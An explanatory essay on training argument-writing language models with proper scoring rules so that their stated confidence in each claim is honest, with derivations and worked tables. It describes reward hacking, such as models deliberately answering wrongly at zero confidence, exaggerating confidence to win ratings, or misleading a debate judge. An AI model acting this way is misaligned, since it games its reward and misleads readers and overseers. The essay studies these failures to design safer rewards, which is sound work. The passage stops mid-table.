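# Proper scoring rules for the confidence stated in machine-written arguments

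## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known. Forecasters get the best grade on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. A meteorologist proposed the best-known rule in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. In the past few years, researchers have started using these rules to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to state how sure they are of an answer.

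An argument generator is a language model that writes text giving reasons for or against a conclusion, such as a case for a new tax or against a merger. Developers usually reward such a model when people rate its text as good or find it persuasive, so assertive wording can be rewarded whether or not the claims are true. Developers could instead have the generator state a probability for each factual claim, and reward it using a proper scoring rule once someone has checked the claims.

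### What the usual rewards measure

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a text, a process outside the model assigns it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only measure of the text's quality, so if a text scored well because of a falsehood, the falsehood becomes more likely along with everything else in the text.

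Ratings of open-ended writing commonly come from human preferences. People read pairs of texts and pick the better one, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those picks. The reward model then grades far more texts than people could read. It gives each text a single rating for overall quality, so a high rating for a 600-word essay doesn't show which of its claims earned the rating and which were wrong.

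*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long study of possible truthfulness standards for AI, considers what happens when a system is rewarded according to how people respond to its statements. The reward can come from paid raters or from something a reader does later, such as clicking a headline, buying a product or donating after a political advert. Evans and colleagues expect the system to produce some falsehoods wherever those people fail to penalise them reliably. Checking a statement takes time, while anyone can tell at once that it is witty or appealing. An operator who only wants clicks can get this result without intending it, as long as the system can produce plausible falsehoods and generalise about which kinds are rewarded. The paper also imagines a model that writes overconfident literature reviews because the average user rates bold claims more highly.

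Some researchers reward persuasion directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) bases its reward on the probabilities that a language-model judge assigns to two competing answers. A debater assigned the wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward the better it misleads the judge. The justification is that an opponent is there to expose the deception, and the judge's accuracy did improve. The opponent seems to matter a good deal. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges did well when they heard two sides but struggled when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. An op-ed or a briefing note is much more like the single adviser than the two-sided debate.

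Where a question has a known answer, developers can use a correctness reward, which is a fixed reward for a right answer, whatever confidence the model stated. This does track truth, but Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident, correct answer, and an abstention the same reward as an error. The model therefore has reason to guess when it is unsure rather than abstain.

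### The three steps of the proposal

First, the generator attaches a stated confidence to each claim. A claim is a statement in the text that someone can judge true or false on its own. The stated confidence is the probability the text gives that the claim is true, either as a number ("70%") or in words that map to one ("probably").

Second, the claims resolve, which means it becomes known whether they were true. This may take a minute's search for a claim about last year's traffic counts, but it takes a year for a claim about next year's.

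Third, a proper scoring rule turns each claim's stated confidence and outcome into a reward. The training algorithm then uses the average reward across the text's claims, either in place of a rating or alongside one.

The first two steps require someone to break a text into claims. Evans and colleagues considered this for texts as long as a book. Evaluators would list the claims, then judge each one in the context of the earlier ones. Keeping these tasks separate would let different evaluators grade the same claims and let developers automate one task before the other.

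Under this scheme the reward no longer depends on the reader's reaction. The scoring rule also doesn't measure any of the other qualities that make an argument good, such as whether its claims bear on the conclusion and whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Grading a single probability

Write $q$ for the stated confidence and $a$ for the outcome, with $a=1$ if the claim proves true and $a=0$ if it proves false. The Brier score is the squared difference:

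$$\text{Brier}(q,a) = (q-a)^2$$

Lower is better, so a trainer uses its negative as the reward. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the text gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log}(q,a) = a\log q + (1-a)\log(1-q)$$

Here higher is better, and the maximum is zero.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, state the general definition. A rule $R$, with higher values better, is proper if for every true distribution $p$ and every alternative report $\hat p$

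$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(p,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(\hat p,y)]$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution is the only report that maximizes the expected score. Strictness matters because a rule that gave every report the same score would be proper but useless.

Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score qualifies. Suppose the claim is true with probability $p$. Then

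$$\mathbb{E}[(q-a)^2] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $q$. The first is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest expected score. A report that differs from $p$ by 0.1 raises the expected score by 0.01, and one that differs by 0.3 raises it by 0.09, so the penalty grows faster than the size of the misreport.

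Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property, such as the plain distance $|q-a|$. Its expected value is $p + q(1-2p)$, which keeps falling as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half, so a writer who is 60% sure would do best to claim certainty. Training an argument generator on this formula would teach it to overstate its confidence, even though the reward looks like a test of accuracy.

The Brier and log scores differ in how they treat extreme confidence. The Brier penalty is at most 1, but the log penalty has no limit. A false claim receives a log penalty of 4.6 (in natural logarithms) at 99% confidence, 9.2 at 99.99%, and infinity at 100%. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, met this problem while building an online program that trains people to make probabilistic predictions. He wanted to limit the penalty because one terrible prediction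 can otherwise swamp hundreds of good ones, making the average a poor measure of skill. A limit also helps when training combines the score with a reward for correctness. Some of these combined rewards are higher for a deliberately wrong answer given with low confidence than for an honest attempt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, and Damani and colleagues show that the unbounded log score is open to it.

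### Calibration and discrimination

A scoring rule grades one claim at a time. Calibration is a property of many claims together: it is the agreement between stated confidence and frequency, so that claims stated at 70% prove true 70% of the time. In symbols,

$$\Pr(a=1 \mid q=c) = c \quad\text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $N$ claims into $M$ groups by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten) and, in each group $B_m$, compares the share of claims that were true, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. ECE is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

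$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a useful diagnostic but a poor reward. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true. One writer states 60% confidence in every claim. Another states 90% for fifty claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% for the other fifty, of which 15 are true. Both writers have an ECE of zero, but the first tells the reader nothing about which claims to rely on.

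The missing quality is discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The first writer gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the second gets 0.81. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A writer whose confidences all fell between 95% and 99% could have a perfect AUROC and still be severely overconfident.

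The Brier score measures both. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score equals the uncertainty of the claims, which depends only on what share of them is true, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. (Murphy called discrimination "resolution", which here means something else.) Both writers face an uncertainty of 0.24, and neither has a calibration penalty. The first gets no credit for discrimination and scores 0.24, while the second gets a credit of 0.09 and scores 0.15. Training a generator to lower its Brier score therefore discourages it from stating the base rate for every claim, provided it has some ability to tell which claims are more likely to be true.

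### A worked example

A generator might argue for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. Its case rests on three claims, each with a stated confidence: traffic in the zone will fall within a year (0.9), buses will run faster (0.7), and shops in the zone will not lose trade (0.6). A year later, the first two claims have proved true and the third false. The last column scores the same argument with every claim at 0.99, roughly the confidence a reader would infer from a confident columnist's prose.

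| Claim | Stated confidence | Outcome | Brier score | Brier score at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic falls | 0.9 | true | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Buses run faster | 0.7 | true | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Shops keep their trade | 0.6 | false | 0.36 | 0.9801 |
| Mean | | | 0.153 | 0.327 |

The measured version wins, and by a wider margin on the log score, where the means are −0.46 and −1.54. But it wins only because a claim failed. Had the shops kept their trade, the bold version would have had a Brier score of 0.0001 against 0.087, where lower is better. If the measured version's three probabilities are right and the claims are independent, all three come true 38% of the time, and the bold version then scores better. A proper scoring rule ensures only that the right probabilities score best on average. Under those same assumptions, the expected Brier score is 0.18 for the measured version and 0.26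 for the bold one. A trainer needs many resolved claims to distinguish that difference from luck.

How the score changes the model depends on the algorithm. Damani and colleagues use a modified form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model samples several texts for one prompt, each text receives its reward $r_i$, and the algorithm judges each text relative to its group:

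$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Texts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. If the group held only the two congestion-charge arguments, the rewards would be −0.153 for the measured text and −0.327 for the bold one, with a mean of −0.240. Only the measured text is above the mean, so the update would make it more likely and the bold text less likely. If all three claims had come true, the update would have done the opposite.

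### Where the ideas come from

Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 to verify probabilistic weather forecasts. His version summed the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event it gives twice the figure used above. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the later theory through McCarthy's early formalisation (1956), Winkler's study of people who assess probabilities (1969), Savage's account of how to elicit beliefs (1971), Schervish's characterisation (1989), and Gneiting and Raftery's comprehensive treatment (2007), which most machine-learning papers now cite.

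Savage's result explains why there are so many proper rules. Any strictly convex curve $G(p)$, one that bends upwards everywhere, defines such a rule. When a forecaster reports $q$, the score is the height of the tangent to the curve at $q$, measured at the outcome, 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ therefore expects a score equal to that tangent's height at $p$. Every tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when the tangent touches at $p$, which means reporting $q=p$. The curve $G(p)=p^2-p$ gives the negative Brier score. Other curves give other strictly proper rules, and a trainer can choose among them according to which errors should be penalized most.

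The idea of applying calibration to a machine's wording is much more recent. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues called a chat model linguistically calibrated if the doubt or confidence in its words matches the likelihood that its response is correct. The chat models of the time were very poorly calibrated in this sense. The researchers could predict quite accurately whether a response would be right, even though the model's wording did not reflect this. When they fed that prediction into a model with controllable wording, its expressions of confidence improved a great deal.

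A year later, *Truthful AI* discussed calibration as one property that evaluators could test. For training, it suggested using human judgements of whether statements are true. It also explained why evaluators should treat hedged claims differently from bold ones on disputed questions. An evaluator who cannot determine how minimum wages affect employment can still mark down a text that presents the effect as certain.

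In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They gave it 21 kinds of arithmetic question, measured how often it answered each kind correctly, and trained it to state that success rate as its confidence. After training on addition and subtraction alone, it scored a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. This was better than the 0.341 for a fixed confidence carried over from the training questions. On multiplication and division it did no better than the fixed confidence (0.155 against 0.153), so the skill transferred only in part.

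Lin and colleagues wrote that their supervised training was "less principled and flexible" than reinforcement learning with rewards from a proper scoring rule, and this remark matters more to the present proposal than their numbers do. They chose supervised training because OpenAI's interface made it easier. Damani and colleagues have since built the reinforcement learning version for single answers. Band and colleagues have built it for whole paragraphs, and they score a reader forecast, the probabilities that a reader gives to possible answers after reading the text.

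### Who has proposed it for arguments

Explicit proposals to reward an argument generator with a proper score on the claims in its own arguments are hard to find, but several lines of work are similar in different ways.

Researchers in computational argumentation already attach numbers to machine-written arguments. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) both have a model write short arguments for and against a statement, then ask for a confidence between 0% and 100% in each. Their nearly identical prompts ask for "well-calibrated" estimates, which is almost the first step of the proposal. But the model must say how sure it is that an argument "presents a compelling case", which in the 2025 prompt explicitly covers both the argument's truth and how well it supports the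 statement. No later event will show whether an argument was 70% compelling. The number therefore can't be scored unless someone first separates out the factual part, such as whether shops lost trade, which can eventually be checked.

*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) ties arguments to outcomes that do resolve. People or artificial agents argue over time about the probability of an event, such as an election result or a change in inflation. Some arguments propose a forecast, others call for raising or lowering it, and the system flags agents whose forecasts look irrational given the arguments. The aim is a more accurate group forecast. Because the probability is for the event and the arguments are used to adjust it, the scheme covers resolution explicitly but hardly addresses how to train a writer.

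The closest work to the third step is on grading written text. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) constructs proper scoring rules for prose. A language model extracts what a text reports on each of a list of points and does the same for a trusted reference text, and a proper rule then scores the first against the second. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) applies this approach to students' reviews of each other's homework, treating the instructor's review as the truth, and tunes the rule to agree with the instructor's own grades. A peer review resembles an argument in that it gives reasons and a verdict. One reason the paper gives for this approach is that fabricated comments may receive a higher expected score when a language model grades the reviews directly. However, the writers are students, and the "truth" is another person's opinion, which is available immediately.

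*Opinion Article Scoring System*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, is the one scheme that names opinion writing as its subject. Unlike the other schemes, it pays participants for predicting the group's average view. The payment is $1-(m-\bar p)^2$, where $m$ is the prediction and $\bar p$ is the (slightly adjusted) average. This Brier-type rule elicits honest predictions of what the group thinks, so a participant who expects the group to be wrong earns the most by accurately predicting its mistaken view.

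## Theory: whether confidence stays honest when other things are rewarded too

A proper scoring rule grades only the confidence attached to a claim. A developer who also wants good answers or readable arguments has to add a second reward, and the combined reward can favour behaviour the developer didn't want. Simple algebra can distinguish harmless additions from those that give the model an incentive to answer badly on purpose or overstate its confidence.

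### A perfect score for a useless answer

Suppose a model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right. If the model states that chance honestly, its expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, the lowest possible for that answer. The penalty is 0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and zero for an answer that is certain to be right. It is also zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, as long as the model states 0% confidence. A model that is only fairly sure when London introduced its congestion charge would therefore minimize its expected penalty by giving a year it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

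The log score has the same flaw. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a model on each score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero both times.

One way round the problem is to keep the score away from the answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model write its answer first and then apply the Brier score only to the token (the unit of text a model produces) that gives the confidence. If $\pi_i$ is the model's probability of writing $i$ per cent, the loss is

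$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}\pi_i\left(a-\tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The expected loss is provably lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to its true chance of being right. A model that is right two times in three should write 67%. Since this loss doesn't reward the choice of answer, the model gains nothing by choosing a worse one, but it also doesn't learn to choose a better one. A developer who wants both honest confidence and better answers has to combine rewards.

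### Adding a reward for correct answers

Damani and colleagues add one point for a right answer to the negative Brier score. With $q$ for the stated confidence and $a$ for the outcome, as before, the reward is

$$R = a-(q-a)^2$$

The expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p) = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Their theorem follows from the right-hand side. Whatever answer the model gives, its best report is $q=p$, because any other report lowers the reward. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If its candidate answers have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 of being right, the rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.

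The reward formulas make this result easier to trust. A right answer gets $1-(1-q)^2$, which is never below zero, and a wrong answer gets $-q^2$, which is never above zero. A wrong answer therefore never scores higher than a right one, whatever confidence is stated for each, so the model has nothing to gain from being wrong.

The theorem takes $p$ as given. A written answer is either right or wrong, and Damani and colleagues point out that the uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computing power. A model that estimates its own knowledge poorly could satisfy the theorem as well as it can and still be badly calibrated.

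Honest confidence also depends on an accurate checker. If a checker mislabels 10% of claims at random, a claim with a 95% chance of being true has only an 86% chance of being marked true, so reporting 86% earns the best expected score. A model trained this way would learn to understate its confidence in claims that are probably true.

Squaring $p$ changes how much a model gains from effort. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases. The combined reward therefore gives a model less reason to improve on its hardest questions, but more reason to check its facts. A claim with an even chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.25. If the model looks the matter up first and then states 100% or 0%, the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise,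 an average of 0.5. A plain correctness reward would average 0.5 with or without the check. For an argument generator with access to a search engine, the added reason to check facts may matter more than the loss of effort on hard questions.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the size of the Brier term. Give it a weight $\lambda$, so that the reward is $a-\lambda(q-a)^2$. An honest answer then earns $p-\lambda p(1-p)$ on average. With the Brier term doubled ($\lambda=2$) this becomes

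$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is between zero and one half. An honest answer with a 30% chance earns −0.12, while a deliberate error at zero confidence earns 0. The table gives the expected reward of an honest answer under several schemes. An entry below zero means that the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and doubled Brier | Correctness and log score |
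|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, giving up brings a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues conclude that the log version is the more vulnerable of the two, since giving up is the better option on more questions.

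In theory, the reward favors giving up only on questions where the model's chance of being right is below the threshold, which can make the harm hard to notice. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training while the model gives up on part of the dataset. When they trained a model on one set of questions, accuracy fell on easy questions too, though hard ones lost the largest share of theirs. In an argument, the claims with a 30% or 50% chance of being right are often the ones in dispute, so a badly weighted reward is most likely to harm the disputed claims.

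The doubled Brier column also has a low point, at a chance of 0.25. Below it, any small drop in accuracy raises the reward, so training in small steps would push the model towards giving up. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a small improvement raises the reward, but giving up altogether would raise it further. The direction of training in that range probably depends on the answers the model happens to sample.

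Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. They attach the weight to the correctness reward, but attaching it to the score instead comes to the same thing. Let $S(q,a)$ be any proper score for which lower is better. An honest answer earns $p-\lambda[pS(p,1)+(1-p)S(p,0)]$ on average. The slope of this expression, meaning how fast the reward grows as the answer gets better, is

$$1-\lambda\,[S(p,1)-S(p,0)]$$

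The other terms cancel because, at the honest report, a tiny change in stated confidence does not change the expected score. The bracket is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at a stated confidence of $p$. At 10% confidence, the Brier and log scores penalize being right more than being wrong, and the correctness reward has to offset the difference. The condition is therefore that $\lambda[S(p,1)-S(p,0)]$ never exceeds 1.

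For the Brier score, the bracket is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$, which is at most 1, so the largest safe weight is one, the weight Damani and colleagues chose. For the log score, the bracket is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed correctness reward can offset it at every confidence. A right answer stated at 1% confidence loses 4.6 on the log score and gains one point for being right, for a total of −3.6, while a wrong answer stated at 1% loses only 0.01.

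Clipping deals with this by forbidding extreme reports. Tan and colleagues convert whole percentages from 0 to 100 into probabilities between 1/202 and 201/202, so the largest log penalty is $\ln 202$, or about 5.3. They test a log score weighted by $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19. With this weight, a right answer at the lowest permitted confidence earns a total reward of zero and a wrong one earns slightly less, so deliberate errors no longer increase the reward.

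The smaller weight is essential. With clipping but the log score at full weight, a deliberate error at the lowest confidence would receive a penalty of about 0.005, while an honest 30% answer would still receive 0.31. Clipping also prevents a model from stating different confidence for a claim it believes at 99.6% and one it believes at 99.99%, which is a real loss for a text that mixes well-established facts with merely likely ones.

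### Conditions for any pair of rewards

Damani and colleagues keep the correctness reward fixed. Tan and colleagues let it vary with confidence. They write any such scheme as two functions, $f(q)$ for a right answer at confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. They want honest confidence to be the best report, and they want better answers to earn more when the confidence is honest. They also want $f$ to rise and $g$ to fall as confidence rises, though they show that this follows from the first demand. For smooth functions, a scheme satisfies all of this if and only if

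$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\frac{g'(q)}{q}=h(q)\le 0 \quad\text{for all } q \text{ between 0 and 1}$$
$$\text{and}\quad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the values the rewards approach as confidence falls to zero. If $h$ is strictly negative, the honest report is the only best one.

The equation in the first line keeps the report honest. Stating a slightly higher confidence gains a little if the answer is right and loses a little if it is wrong. The equation makes the expected gain and loss cancel at $q=p$, and a negative $h$ makes that point a maximum.

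The second line ensures that a model can't gain by giving an answer that is less likely to be right. The honest expected reward grows with $p$ at a rate of $f(p)-g(p)$, the difference between the rewards for being right and being wrong at that confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer only needs to check that it isn't negative there. The Brier score alone fails, with $f(0)=-1$ and $g(0)=0$. Correctness with the doubled Brier score has the same two values, so it fails too. The reward of Damani and colleagues just passes, because both values are zero.

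The reward has to rise with the chance of being correct over the whole range, because a model can always make its answers worse. Suppose its best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, but the reward is higher at 10%. The model can give its best answer one time in three, write gibberish otherwise, and truthfully state 10%. Tan and colleagues use this strategy to explain why honest reports alone are not enough, since the model would be perfectly calibrated while deliberately giving worse answers.

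They also prove that rounding does little damage. If a model may state only certain values, its best choice is one of the two permitted values on either side of the true probability. With whole percentages, the error is at most one point. Five verbal grades, from "almost certainly not" to "almost certainly", would have much wider gaps, but the writer would still have no reason to skip over a nearer grade for a more impressive one.

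### Penalties based on when a reader would rely on a claim

Another line of work starts from the decision to answer or stay silent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests graded only on accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. The remedy set out in an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected reward for answering is

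$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75 the 2025 text prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The paper wants these targets added to the mainstream tests that developers already use, such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches as pass or fail. It also wants the target in plain view, since developers would otherwise struggle to agree on the right one.

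A single target only shows whether the model's confidence lies above or below it. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turn the idea into a score for a stated probability by averaging over all targets. It helps to picture a crowd of readers, each with a personal threshold $t$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reader relies on a claim if the stated confidence $q$ is at least $t$. A true claim is then worth 1 to each of the readers who rely on it, and a false claim costs each of them $t/(1-t)$. Adding up over the readers with thresholds below $q$ gives

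$$f(q)=\int_0^q 1\,dt=q$$
$$g(q)=-\int_0^q\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=q+\ln(1-q)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that honest confidence is the only best report for any $p$ below 1. Only an honest report attracts exactly the readers who benefit. A writer who overstates its confidence also attracts readers whose thresholds lie between $p$ and $q$, who lose on average, while a writer who understates it turns away readers who would have gained.

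This score penalizes confident errors heavily. A false claim stated at 90% earns −1.40, and one stated at 99% earns −3.62, while a true claim can never earn more than 1. The penalty has no limit, yet deliberate errors bring no advantage, because both $f$ and $g$ are zero at zero confidence. So "bounded" is a slightly misleading label for what makes a score safe, since an unlimited penalty for confident falsehoods is compatible with honest effort. The log score fails because its penalty for truths stated with low confidence is also unlimited.

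The crowd's thresholds need not be evenly spread. If $m(t)$ is the weight on threshold $t$, the rewards become $f(q)=\int_0^q m(t)\,dt$ and $g(q)=-\int_0^q m(t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$. With $m(t)=2(1-t)$, these are $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which is the reward of Damani and colleagues. Their scheme is therefore the threshold scheme for a crowd made up mostly of readers who need little convincing.

Tan and colleagues show that every scheme that meets their conditions is a weighted average over thresholds, plus fixed rewards for right and wrong answers, where the reward for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, have already trained a model with strictly proper rewards built on the same thresholds.

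This makes the choice of scoring rule a practical one for an argument generator. Someone skimming an op-ed will accept a claim that is probably true, while a minister about to sign an order may need 95% confidence. A developer who knows the audience can choose a rule weighted toward that audience's thresholds instead of using the Brier score by convention.

### Which way the errors lean

All these schemes agree on the ideal report. They differ in how they treat a model that misses it, and real models will miss it. The penalty for stating $q$ when the truth is $p$ is

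$$\int_p^q (x-p)\,[-h(x)]\,dx$$

so $-h(x)$ measures how steeply the scheme punishes errors around confidence $x$. The Brier score has the same steepness everywhere. If the steepness grows towards 1, overstating costs more than understating by the same amount, and an unsure model does better to err low. If it grows towards 0, the model does better to err high.

Tan and colleagues build two adjustable families on this idea, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, and place them on a range from overconfident to underconfident. The plain correctness reward, which Overconfidence-$k$ approaches as $k$ grows, is at the overconfident end. Correctness with Brier is in the middle, and the evenly averaged threshold score is at the underconfident end. The next table applies their formulas to a claim with a 0.6 chance of being true.

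| Scheme | Cost of stating 0.8 | Cost of stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Evenly averaged thresholds | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The averaged threshold score penalises overstating about twice as much as understating. These differences would not affect a perfect optimiser, which would state 0.6 under every scheme but the first. Tan and colleagues expect them to matter when a model is too small to learn good calibration or when training is difficult, and their trained models mostly lean the way the order predicts.

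For persuasive writing, a scoring scheme that leans towards underconfidence seems the sensible default, because it penalizes overstatement heavily and so counteracts the other pressures that push the text towards boldness. How well it does this depends on how strong those pressures are.

### A rating that rises with stated confidence

The derivation that follows has no published source behind it, but it is short enough to check by hand. Suppose a developer combines the Brier score with a quality rating, and the raters like confident text. In the simplest case, the rating rises in proportion to the stated confidence, and the reward is

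$$R=-\lambda(q-a)^2+wq$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the Brier score and $w$ is the rating gained by moving from no confidence to full confidence. The expected reward is $-\lambda(q-p)^2-\lambda p(1-p)+wq$. Its slope in $q$ is $-2\lambda(q-p)+w$, which is zero at

$$q^*=p+\frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

If this value exceeds 1, the best report is 1. With $\lambda=1$, $w=0.4$ and $p=0.6$, the writer states a confidence of 0.8. It loses 0.04 on the Brier score and gains 0.08 on the rating.

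Any positive $w$ produces some exaggeration. The Brier penalty is nearly flat around the honest report, so a small increase in stated confidence barely changes the expected penalty, while the rating rises in proportion to the increase. A correctness reward doesn't reduce the exaggeration, because it is the same at every stated confidence. A developer can limit the exaggeration by lowering $w$ relative to $\lambda$. To keep the exaggeration below 0.05, $w$ must be less than a tenth of $\lambda$.

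The exaggeration is the same for all claims until the stated confidence reaches the 100% cap. In the example, a 30% claim appears as 50% and a 60% claim as 80%, so a reader who knew the two weights could subtract 20 percentage points to recover the original probability. But every claim with a probability of 80% or more appears as 100%, so the reader can't distinguish a claim the writer is nearly certain of from one that fails one time in five.

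A score that is steeper near certainty avoids this collapse. Put the averaged threshold score in place of the Brier score, with the same weights, and the best report satisfies

$$1-q^*=\frac{1-p}{1+w/\lambda}$$

The writer now divides its stated doubt by 1.4 instead of adding 0.2 to its confidence. It states 71% for a claim it believes at 60%, and 93% for one it believes at 90%. It states 100% only when it is certain. The two scores are equally steep at 50%, so neither has an unfair advantage there. The new score does worse at low confidence, where the writer states 29% for a claim it knows is false, compared with 20% under the Brier score. That seems a good trade for most arguments, since writers seldom build a case on claims they give almost no chance.

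*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a closely related problem in the economics of expert advice, in which an expert receives a proper score but also cares what the listener decides. In the paper's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. The forecaster's total payoff is the score plus the private benefit, and this total need not be proper even though the score is.

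In the mayor's case, the temptation to lie depends on how close the decision is. Say the mayor moves indoors at a 50% chance of rain, and the kickback is worth 0.05 on the Brier scale. A forecaster who believes 45% can get the mayor to move by stating 50%, which adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty. For one who believes 10%, the same lie adds 0.16, more than the kickback is worth, so that forecaster will be honest. A generator rewarded for getting readers to act would probably behave the same way. It would have the most reason to misstate its confidence when the reader's decision is close, which is when accurate numbers are most useful.

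Boutilier restores the incentive for honesty with what he calls a compensation rule. The listener works out the expert's private benefit and chooses a payment so that the two sum to a proper score. For a rating that rises with confidence, the simplest version subtracts $wq$ from the reward, which requires knowing $w$. If $w$ is 0.4 and the developer subtracts only $0.3q$, confidence is still overstated by 0.05.

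Boutilier also proves limits on the misreport when the listener knows the expert's interests only roughly, and these limits tighten as the score becomes more sharply curved. The formula for $q^*$ is an instance of the same relationship, since it divides the slope of the bonus by the curvature of the score. Unlike the mayor, a developer can measure how much confidence is rewarded by having the reward model grade the same text at several stated confidences. But wording also conveys confidence, and a correction based on the printed number would miss a text that states 70% but is worded as if the claim were certain.

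### A rating that ignores stated confidence

Now suppose the rating depends on a claim's content and not on its stated confidence. Write it as $r(x)$ for a claim $x$ with a chance $p(x)$ of being true. The expected reward is

$$r(x)-\lambda\,[q-p(x)]^2-\lambda\,p(x)[1-p(x)]$$

The rating does not depend on $q$, so honest confidence remains the best report for every claim. This appears to be good news for anyone who wants to keep quality ratings. The derivation, like the last, is elementary and has no published source.

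However, the writer of an argument also chooses the claims. A case for a congestion charge, unlike an answer to a test question, can use any claim the writer thinks of. With honest confidence and $\lambda=1$, the writer will look for the claim with the highest value of $r(x)-p(x)[1-p(x)]$. The table compares four candidates, with made-up ratings. The last column adds one point for a true claim, which changes the total to $r(x)+p(x)^2$.

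| Claim | Chance of being true | Rating | Rating and Brier | With a correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
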